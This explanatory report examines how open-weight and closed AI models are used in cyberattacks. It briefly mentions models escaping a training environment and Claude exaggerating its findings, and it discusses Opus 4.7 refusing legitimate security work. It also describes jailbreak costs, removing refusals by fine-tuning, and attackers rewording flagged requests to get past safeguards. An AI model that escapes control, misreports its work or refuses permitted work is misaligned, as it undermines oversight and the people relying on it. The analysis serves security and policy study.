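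Xiao and colleagues accept this, but argue that building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts. If they are right, removing that step matters more than the number of remaining steps suggests, because criminals have long been able to do others, such as luring people to websites.

The need to deliver an exploit protects some targets more than others. Someone who wants the files of one hospital has to learn which browser its staff use, persuade one of them to open a page and then find a way from that computer to the files. Much of this requires private information. A thief who will take anyone's passwords needs almost no private information. Firefox has about 200 million users. If a malicious page reached one in 100,000 of them (an invented rate) before the fix arrived, it would reach 2,000 computers, and the $1,000 exploit would have cost 50 cents per victim.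 However, a widespread attack is easier to notice, and Mozilla can then ship an urgent fix outside its normal schedule.

Past attacks show that releasing a fix does not guarantee safety. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. The attackers did not need to develop an exploit quickly, because so many organisations still had not installed the fix.

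Attackers do not always need an exploit. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by the blog Hive Security, found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of breaches. This was the most common entry point, but more than two-thirds of breaches began in some other way. If exploits became easier to develop, that 31 per cent could rise considerably, but the other breaches would not be directly affected.

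### Faster updates

The patch gap has two parts. In the first, the fix is visible in public code but users cannot install it yet. In the second, the update is available but some users have not installed it. Epoch's experiment concerned the first part, when even users who install updates promptly are exposed.

For the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait before release was 19 days. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, that wait leaves 17 days in which it works on every Firefox user. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, and a seven-day wait would leave only five days, so the change could cut this kind of exposure by about 70 per cent. The remaining exposure is hard to eliminate because browsers need several days of testing before release, as Antipov notes, and the fastest of Epoch's attempts took half a day.

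Attackers may also start as soon as a proposed fix is public. KIberblick reports that a maintainer of the programming language OCaml published a proposed security fix in August and someone scanned it within ten minutes. This suggests that automated systems already watch for such changes, although a scan is not an attack.

The second part of the gap depends on users and their employers. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues regard that as fast. Companies update a few machines first because a faulty patch can break them.

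### Later publication

The other remedy is to show attackers less. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

Mozilla already withholds some information that could help attackers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the company restricts access to reports of fixed security bugs until most users have updated. It has also resumed withholding regression tests until release. These small programs check whether an old bug has returned, and they can reveal how the bug works.

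Hiding the reports and tests probably hinders attackers less than hiding the fix itself. Xiao and colleagues gave their models neither the restricted reports nor the tests for the Firefox patches, but Mythos Preview still built eight exploits from the changed code and a few basic facts. Withholding the reports and tests might have slowed a weaker model more.

Keeping the whole fix private would close most of the first part of the gap, but outsiders could not then check the change, as they normally can in an open-source project. It would do much less for the second part, because anyone can compare the new program with the old one once an update ships. The Windows results show that Mythos Preview could learn enough from finished programs without source code. Ament and colleagues have not tested this with open-weight models, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

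Mozilla also plans to spread out its fixes so that flaws in different layers of the browser do not become public at the same time. A published fix would then reveal only one of the two flaws an attacker needs, and the attacker would have to find the other. GLM-5.3 did find the other flaw itself when it attacked the most recent releases in Epoch's experiment, so the plan would not have stopped those attacks. The plan will work only if the flaws that attackers must find themselves become rare, and Mozilla is trying to achieve this by searching for them with the strongest closed models. The company has not said when the new schedule will begin, and it does not want to delay repairs just to fit the schedule.

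The number of fixes makes any such schedule harder to arrange. Since February, Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159 alone contained 167. If a model could turn only one in twenty of these into a useful part of an attack, attackers would still have about eight to use. But slowing the fixes down would do more harm than good, because each one removes a flaw from every browser that installs it.

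Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws instead, for example by rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust that prevent common memory errors. This would help whatever happens to the patch gap, but rewriting old software takes years.

Browsers are close to the best case for defenders, since they update themselves and their makers can afford large security teams. Epoch's researchers are more worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where a fix can take weeks or months to reach users. Medical devices and industrial control systems can be slower still, because their owners may have to wait for a maintenance window or the manufacturer's permission. If an exploit takes two days to build, a device that gets its update after 60 days is exposed for 58 days.

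## How much protection do closed access and safeguards give?

A developer that keeps a model closed can add safeguards against attackers, monitor what they do, and fix any safeguard they get past. These measures don't stop every attacker, and some companies implement them badly. Once a model's weights are public, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, which people can often undo easily.

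### What a download leaves behind

Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it described systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals came with the downloadable weights.

A hosted service can also check who its customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration makes a ban more effective, because a banned customer can't just open a new account with another email address. Z.ai also limited early access to GLM-5.3 to selected partners, but that restriction ended when it released the weights.

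Developers train a model to refuse by adjusting its weights until it tends to decline harmful requests. This training can be reversed because the knowledge needed to answer usually remains in the model. Someone who has the complete weights can train the model further to make it comply again, and the developer can't prevent this. AISI points out that people can redistribute copies of the modified model, so one person with the necessary skill can supply many others who lack it.

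Trained behaviour lasts better when the person running the model wants to keep it. A criminal has no reason to keep a model's refusals, but a hospital running GLM-5.2 would want to keep the model's resistance to hostile text in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI tested whether such text could take over an assistant built on GLM-5.2. Publicly known attacks never succeeded, and the model held out longer against automated attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

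The same is true of filters that users add themselves. In the summer of 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company can put Shieldstral in front of another open-weight model to stop staff or customers from misusing that model, but this does nothing to stop an attacker who has a private copy of it.

### How often models refuse

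Recent tests of refusals look contradictory at first. GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests in one test and none in two others.

| Tester | Model | Task | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests | Most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks | None |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive hacking tasks | None |
| SaferAI | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | Offensive hacking tasks | Too many to finish the test |
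| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Occasional |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Building exploits and attacking a simulated network | None that stopped the work |

The difference comes from how the testers worded the tasks. CAISI gave each of its 30 requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The ten exploit-building tasks came from ExploitBench and mentioned no malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 worked on them for up to 300 turns each and never refused.

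CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the user states no malicious purpose. These tests measured only what people can get by asking, with the trained refusals still in place. CAISI therefore treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

AISI said its tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few times, mainly in tasks that involved working out what a compiled program does, but too inconsistently to prevent AISI from testing it.

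The sharpest contrast between open-weight and closed models comes from tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends. The closed Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

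His point changes what the capability lag means for misuse. CAISI measured the lag with the American models' filters switched off, but criminals normally use those models with the filters on. A criminal who can't get past the filters may do better with a weaker open-weight model that never refuses. Open-weight models could therefore help attackers before they catch up with the best closed model.

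However, heavy refusal also blocks legitimate work. Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's requests even though they were for legitimate work, and it could also refuse a security engineer checking an employer's software. Anthropic describes cybersecurity as a particularly challenging area for safeguards because it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models. A filter that blocks everything resembling an attack would also block much of that scanning.

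Closed models do not always refuse hacking tasks either. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested models from American companies, including one open-weight model, on hacking tasks that target American infrastructure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 62 per cent. On the hard challenges it refused only 13 per cent of the time, and most of the other models hardly refused at all. Refusals would matter most on these challenges if a model could complete them. A company that keeps its model closed still needs good safeguards, and trained refusals alone may not be enough.

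### OpenAI's misuse test of gpt-oss

Since people can remove a model's refusals, a developer considering releasing the weights needs to know what the model could do without those refusals. OpenAI studied this for gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, using a method Wallace et al. call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that a specially trained version of gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed model, on professional-level hacking puzzles. Researchers had trained it on school- and university-level puzzles, along with some others that did not appear in the tests, and had taught it to browse the web. The score is an estimate of how often a model would solve each puzzle at least once in 12 attempts.

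OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, making 30 attempts for each test. No model solved any of them, even with hints. The company's safety advisers concluded that the specially trained model remained below "High", a level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's own risk rules. Three outside reviewers examined the method, and OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations.

This is better evidence than an ordinary refusal test because OpenAI assumed that attackers would alter the model. Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training tools. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it may sound because OpenAI could monitor and ban o3's users. An unguarded model that was almost as good could still have helped someone whom OpenAI would have caught using o3. The case for release therefore depended on both models being too weak to cause serious harm.

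The simulated networks were too hard to show how close either model was to success. A model that succeeded in one in ten attempts would still fail 30 times in a row about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). OpenAI acknowledged that its puzzle results were probably lower bounds, because a better harness could raise the model's scores.

Later models limit how far the study's conclusion applies to open weights in general. UK AISI and CAISI saw Kimi K3 complete a simulated intrusion without special training for misuse, and GLM-5.3 has since built working browser exploits. OpenAI used different networks in its tests, so the results are not directly comparable, but repeating the study on either of these models could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

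Removing the refusals from gpt-oss gave attackers a fairly weak hacking model. Removing them from a much stronger model gives attackers more capability. Refusals therefore matter more as models improve, but they don't become harder to remove. OpenAI's method is still useful for new models if the developer uses it before releasing the weights and is willing to cancel the release.

### What it costs to get past a closed model

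People can also get past the safeguards on closed models, sometimes very cheaply. The non-profit FAR.AI tested four closed models with several hundred thousand prompts about hacking and chemical, biological and other weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable jailbreaks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given area.

In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works in every area tested, varies more than a hundredfold between models. Developing one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58, and a jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

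Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking did little more than an open-weight model's to stop someone with $24 to spend. Attackers can also choose among models, so strong safeguards on one do little good if an equally capable one is badly protected. FAR.AI makes this argument about closed models, but it applies to open-weight ones too. When a company improves its filters, they prevent less harm if criminals can download a model that is good enough for their purposes.

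The $14,000 estimate doesn't guarantee safety either. It is based on a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI did not try every known kind of attack. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A criminal group that expects to collect a large ransom could also afford $14,000.

But the provider can make the group pay again by repairing the safeguard. A $14,000 jailbreak would cost the group $1,000 a day if it lasted two weeks, but less than $40 a day if it lasted a year, so the speed of repair can matter as much as the strength of the original safeguard. Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws to companies. By contrast, someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can keep using that copy indefinitely.

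FAR.AI found that every weakness it identified belonged to a known class that other companies already defended against. This reflects badly on the companies that left those defences out, but it also means that they can fix models already in use.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of attackers misusing a closed model shows how safeguards can fail and what a provider can do afterwards. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

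Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or reported passwords and other credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Claude's trained refusals had failed to stop them. They were eventually detected because the activity continued for so long. A monitor can catch a campaign even if it misses almost every individual request. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flagging each malicious request, independently of the others. It will almost certainly miss someone who makes a single request, but over 5,000 requests the chance of at least one alarm is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). False alarms make this harder in practice. If legitimate requests set off the monitor just as often, the provider's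 staff would have to sort through a thousand false alarms for every million of them.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the filters that look for hacking and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. These measures depended on records of what the attackers had done and control over the service they used. The developer of an open-weight model has neither when somebody runs a private copy, so it can't identify the victims from its own records and warn them.

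Closed access still did not prevent the harm. Anthropic's ban came after the attackers had entered some systems and taken data, and it could not stop the group from switching to another model. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, connected by its own software, so it might have been able to replace Claude without starting again. Losing access to Claude probably did set the group back, because open-weight models were further behind closed ones then than in 2026. As the available substitutes improve, a ban will set attackers back less.

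Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the campaign, and the company benefits from showing that its monitoring works. It also can't know how many campaigns it has missed. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that developers could reliably distinguish criminal hacking from security work, as did Uren. This case shows that a provider can sometimes do so, at least when an operation is large and persistent, but it gives little evidence of how often smaller ones go undetected.

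If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators could have found the operation only through traces on the victims' systems. Those traces might not have shown that the attackers used a model, or which one.

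## Have open-weight models led to real attacks, and by whom?

Attackers have used open-weight models, but the confirmed damage is small. Investigators have found these models in operations by state-linked groups from Russia and China, and by a lone hacker in Zhuhai, China. In the best-documented cases, the model did minor work or failed, and the attackers used it through a hosted service. Closed models clearly helped attackers in several break-ins.

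### Novices

In theory, beginners have the most to gain, because a model can supply skills they lack. RAND's first trial found no significant gain for people using the chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same hacking challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's closed models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Nearly all the human participants had failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours.

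In the second test, the researchers, rather than novices, typed the instructions. They used no real security knowledge, but stepped in when a process hung. This is fairly convincing evidence that a user needs little security knowledge. But a real beginner would also have to install the program and notice when something had gone wrong, and the simulated systems had no defenders. The reported times and costs may also be slightly too low, because in one case a model continued from where a different model had stopped on the same system.

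GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on other short hacking tasks in June, so an open-weight model could probably solve many of these challenges too. A novice would not need eight expensive chips to try, since hosting companies rent access to the model. Smaller models need less hardware. Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, told the podcast ChinaTalk that a recent Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could probably run on his laptop. He thought it reasonable to expect a model that automates intrusions fairly well to run on modest hardware within 12 to 18 months.

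The best-documented novice attacker did not need open-weight models. In June 2026, OALABS Research described a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, both closed models. OALABS had obtained a copy of his files from a hacked machine he used as a base. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he once asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name and LinkedIn profile. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

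OALABS found that the attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the rest, from finding weaknesses to collecting the data. The safeguards barely slowed him down. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded his requests and carried on. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

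Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with a model on his own computer, such as Qwen 3.6. That is plausible, given how well Qwen models did in Lebovic's small test, but nobody has checked by repeating the attacks. The case also suggests that open weights would have added little for this hacker. Closed services objected in fewer than 1 per cent of his sessions, so a private model would have offered him mainly secrecy, in which he showed little interest, and perhaps a lower price.

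The evidence about low-skilled criminals using open-weight models is mostly talk. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, about a week after its release. He also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs in circulation were not very good. He thought attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions.

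An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could use GLM-5.2 to build their own versions of the illicit chatbots they now buy from one another. They would save money and no longer need a seller, which is a smaller gain than a new ability.

### Skilled criminals

People who already break into networks for a living would mostly gain speed. As a rough comparison, Saxe told ChinaTalk that coding agents have made software engineers perhaps three times as productive, so they might do the same for criminals. He suggested that policymakers plan for three possibilities of about equal weight: nothing changes, cybercrime gets somewhat worse, or attackers use large numbers of agents to greatly expand their business. He called the exact probabilities unimportant, and they are better read as a planning exercise than a forecast.

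Hardware is unlikely to stop an established gang from running a large model privately. At Lambert's price per chip, running GLM-5.3 this way would cost about $800 a day, far less than a large ransom. Saxe thinks a machine small enough for a bedroom could run a trillion-parameter model.

Saxe saw a bigger obstacle in how criminals work. He said that deceiving employees was still the most common way into a network, and that it had worked long before AI could write a fluent email. He cited an FBI report that found AI had added only a little damage so far. Gangs are also businesses with their own habits, and he saw no reason why a ransomware group in Belarus would adopt AI faster than the consultancy Deloitte.

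Fraud may be an exception to the rule that criminals gain only speed. Saxe expected fine-tuned open-weight models to carry on, with very little human supervision, the long false friendships and romances that swindlers use to take people's savings. Today a swindler can manage only a limited number of victims at once. This kind of fraud needs no exploit, so none of the hacking benchmarks measure how good a model is at it.

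Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the fullest account of a skilled individual using a Chinese model. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, dates the case to 30 July. The individual, a man in Zhuhai who calls himself a security researcher, connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source harness and sent it orders through the messaging service Telegram.

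In a session from 7 May, the model chose a known flaw, searched for systems that had it and tried to break in. When that failed, it looked through other recently published flaws, chose a more promising one and tried again, apparently without further instructions. The second attempt failed too, because the vulnerable systems it found required a login. The same man, working by hand with ordinary tools, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He aimed at more than 460 targets across both methods.

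The model had no confirmed successes. Unit 42 stresses that it failed by a narrow margin and that systems with weaker settings would have fallen. That may well be true, but Unit 42 sells protection and so has a reason to emphasise a near miss. In response to one of the user's commands, the harness also started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed his programs, target lists and records to Unit 42's researchers.

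The man had also tried American models. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was his before Unit 42 contacted it. Unit 42 infers that he settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. Safeguards on closed models seem to have pushed him towards a model that did not succeed, unlike in the Addis Ababa case.

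However, he used DeepSeek's own paid service rather than downloading the weights, so DeepSeek could have monitored him and closed his account. The case is therefore better evidence about how loosely DeepSeek polices its service than about the effects of releasing weights.

### States

Saxe told ChinaTalk that national militaries will probably take an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 and privately train it further for the specific operations they want. He imagined a programme that spends $100 million or $1 billion on this and might build simulated or real power stations and factories for the model to practise on. The makers of Stuxnet, the US and Israeli sabotage program, are said to have done something similar by testing it on real centrifuges before using it against Iran's.

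Open weights suit this purpose because a government can retrain them in secret. The countries with the best hackers may gain least. Saxe pointed out that small teams already carry out large espionage operations, so it is unclear how much a shortage of people limits the leading programmes. Second- and third-rank programmes could gain more, because they could use agents instead of spending a decade training people. Armed groups with no hackers could also gain more.

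He was much less sure what such a weapon would achieve. He recalled that a Russian attack on Ukraine's grid had cut power to about 200,000 people for only four hours, after which operators switched to manual control. He joked that if he ran a military research programme he would ask for $2 billion for this and then "sell that really hard". Governments may spend heavily on such models whether or not they work, and outsiders would probably find out late.

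In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a data-stealing program called LAMEHUG in emails to Ukrainian officials. The program sent task descriptions to a language model and ran the commands it returned. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attackers' tools, calls it the first known malicious program to build AI into its attack in this way and attributes it to the Russian group APT28. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in that link.

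CERT-UA also identified the model as Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is one of the firmest identifications on record. The model's contribution is much less clear, because the attackers had fixed the task descriptions in advance and a competent programmer could presumably have written the commands then too.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, makes the strongest claim about harm. It says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to create exploit code. Another, Teleboyi, used it to gather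 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek.

The scripts and logs are good evidence that these groups use the model, but the doubling in attacks is weaker evidence that the model caused the increase. The groups may have hired more people or received new orders in the same period, and TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them. The count also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

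TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and refuses very few requests. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving the stronger Kimi K3, which its researchers believe costs too much for hackers to run. A model that sets a new record on a hacking benchmark may therefore have little effect on real attacks until a cheaper model matches it.

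Chinese groups also use American models. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems after breaking in. The security company CyCraft found that a ten-person business selling hacking software had used ChatGPT to help build a tool for reading an employee's stolen messages during an attack on a Western think tank. At least four hacking groups were customers of that business. The hackers behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also used Claude.

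### Private copies and hosted services

The warnings about open weights mostly concern copies that people run privately. OpenAI has described a Chinese operation that harassed and discredited critics of the Chinese government and ran models locally, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. HEAL Security, which relayed the findings, lists monitoring, profiling and creating content as the models' uses, but not breaking into computers.

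| Attacker | Model | How the attacker reached it | What the model is known to have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (probably), 2025 | Qwen 2.5-Coder, open-weight | Hugging Face's hosted service | Commands for a data-stealing program |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's hosted service | Two failed attempts to break in |
| Grimfengxi, Teleboyi and Huapi | DeepSeek, in one case only "likely" | Unclear | Exploit code, preparation and an attack on an email system |
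| Chinese influence operation | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open-weight | Private copies | Monitoring, profiling and content |
| Hacker in Addis Ababa | Claude and GPT-5.2, closed | Developers' services | Break-ins at 14 or more companies |
| Slime22 | Claude, closed | Developer's service | Movement through a network already breached |

Only the influence operation clearly used private copies. LAMEHUG still depended on released weights, because Hugging Face could not have offered Alibaba's model if Alibaba had kept it closed. But Hugging Face could have blocked the attackers' access, and the program would then have lost its source of commands.

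Saxe argued in June that many attackers had avoided the best models because they feared providers' logs. The man in Zhuhai does not seem to have feared DeepSeek's logs, even though many of his automated attacks were aimed at systems in China. Either some attackers are careless or they do not expect DeepSeek to act. The more careful attackers Saxe had in mind are also the least likely to appear in a table like this.

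### "Black October"

The critical vulnerabilities that gave October 2026 its nickname included flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to manage their code, and in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Anyone who exploited the PHP flaws could take control of the computer running a site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that several research groups had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find a critical PHP flaw. The flaw had existed for 14 years. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but people did not consider it serious at the time.

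The PHP Foundation planned to publish the fixes on 21 October. News of them got out more than six hours early, and many sites shut down rather than wait unprotected. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline temporarily after it came under attack. According to Amazon, attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October.

Those first attackers might have used an open-weight model, a closed one or none. Amazon's finding, as Mowshowitz relays it, includes a date but doesn't identify any tool they used. Others could also have used GLM-5.3 once the fixes were public, since it had already built attacks on Firefox from published fixes, but that is an inference from tests. The only model named in the story is the one used to discover the flaw. That model was closed, and the people using it reported the flaw so that others could fix it.

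The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did far more measurable damage. Thieves began moving money out on 29 October and took about $6.3 billion. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's own account. In June, an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. By September they had compromised another engineer through a fake job interview, and from 20 October they spread to more devices.

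*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service hold a North Korean state group responsible, which North Korea denies. In Binance's account, AI was mainly bait and a target, and the hackers also compromised the company's internal AI tools. Binance names no open-weight model that helped the attackers. The theft it describes resembles dozens of North Korean thefts over the past five years, many of which happened before any model could have been much use.

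The campaign also began about two months before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. The thieves could have started using the model partway through, but they had no obvious need to. Lambert thought the theft was weak evidence of new harm from AI because the cryptocurrency industry has been losing money to hackers throughout its history.

### 100,000 vulnerabilities, 1.4 per cent exploited

On 13 November, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI-assisted searching with most of what his company is seeing. Anthropic's Glasswing programme accounts for only 442 of the entries. The rest come from many other researchers and companies, and the totals do not show which of them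 used open-weight models.

A published vulnerability is a flaw that somebody found and reported, so the total can double without the software becoming less safe if more people search or their tools improve. The software may even become safer, because many reports lead to a repair. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore advises security teams to set priorities by evidence of exploitation, how exposed their systems are and how much an attack would harm the business.

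VulnCheck puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers actually exploit at about 1.4 per cent and says it has stayed steady. This is less comforting than it sounds:

2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 exploited vulnerabilities

2026: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities

If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many flaws. The number of victims would not necessarily double, because a gang with time to attack 50 companies a month can attack only those 50, whether it uses five flaws or ten.

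The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 new vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 674 additions to public lists of exploited ones. It argues against using these figures to calculate the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited, because more organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which raises the first count without affecting the second. The lists also give the date when someone recorded an exploited flaw, which can be long after the attacks began.

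The 1.4 per cent for 2026 may also be too low, and could still rise, because many of the year's vulnerabilities are recent. If the scoreboard's count and VulnCheck's are comparable, about 42,000 of the 100,000 were published between the end of August and mid-November, so attackers had had less than eleven weeks to exploit them.

In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities discovered with AI. One of its researchers concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The finding came a month before GLM-5.3. It covers flaws that researchers discovered with AI and made public, but an attacker who finds a flaw with a private model has no reason to register it.

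The number of published exploits has also grown, but it is even harder to interpret. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a monthly rate about 40 per cent higher than in 2025. Much of the new material is worthless to an attacker. AI-written fakes now commonly appear after a prominent vulnerability becomes public, and the most common reason VulnCheck rejects an entry is that it contains no exploit code.

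Official lists of exploited vulnerabilities, by contrast, omit some that attackers are using. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free system for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five newly registered flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from only 12 internet addresses. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

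The attacks on the decoys show that attackers can start targeting software within a day, even if the official list does not mention it. That speed would fit the use of AI, though ordinary scripts run from 12 addresses could also produce it. The decoys held no real patients' records, and the attacks do not show how many clinics lost data.

### Why the silence is weak evidence

The traces left on a victim's systems may not show which model the attacker used, if any. When Hugging Face discovered an intrusion in 2026, it wrote in a statement, reposted by the forum user yesman, that it did not know whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model was behind it. The attackers turned out to be unreleased OpenAI models that had escaped from a training environment.

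When an attacker runs a private copy of a model, no provider has logs of its use, so investigators depend on luck and attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 saw the Zhuhai operation because the harness exposed it. OALABS had the Addis Ababa hacker's files. CyCraft found the software sellers' screenshots on a public shared drive, and OpenAI could examine the influence operation's ChatGPT sessions. An attacker who used only a private model and left no files exposed would not appear in any of these reports.

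If investigators could name the model in one in 50 attacks that use a private copy, there would be a 36 per cent chance that they had not named it in any of 50 such attacks (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The one-in-50 rate is invented, but even at a considerably better rate, the model could go unidentified in dozens of attacks.

Many victims also don't disclose attacks. A company may fear lawsuits or losing customers, and one that pays a ransom often wants nobody to know. Even victims that report an attack may never find out how it happened.

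Saxe wants a new organisation to fill this gap. He told ChinaTalk that, as far as he knows, no part of the US government or any friendly government tracks all the signs of how adversaries use AI. Ransomware gangs' use of AI cannot be observed directly, so he proposes estimating it with statistical models. He says donors are willing to pay, but people with the right skills are hard to find.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence about some kinds of attack than others. An attacker can hide which model he used, and a small company can hide a theft, but nobody could hide a week without electricity in a large city or the simultaneous failure of hundreds of hospitals. The absence of any such event from these accounts is good evidence that no disaster of that kind had happened, but it is little help in judging whether ordinary break-ins had become 20 per cent more common.

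### Disaster, or little change?

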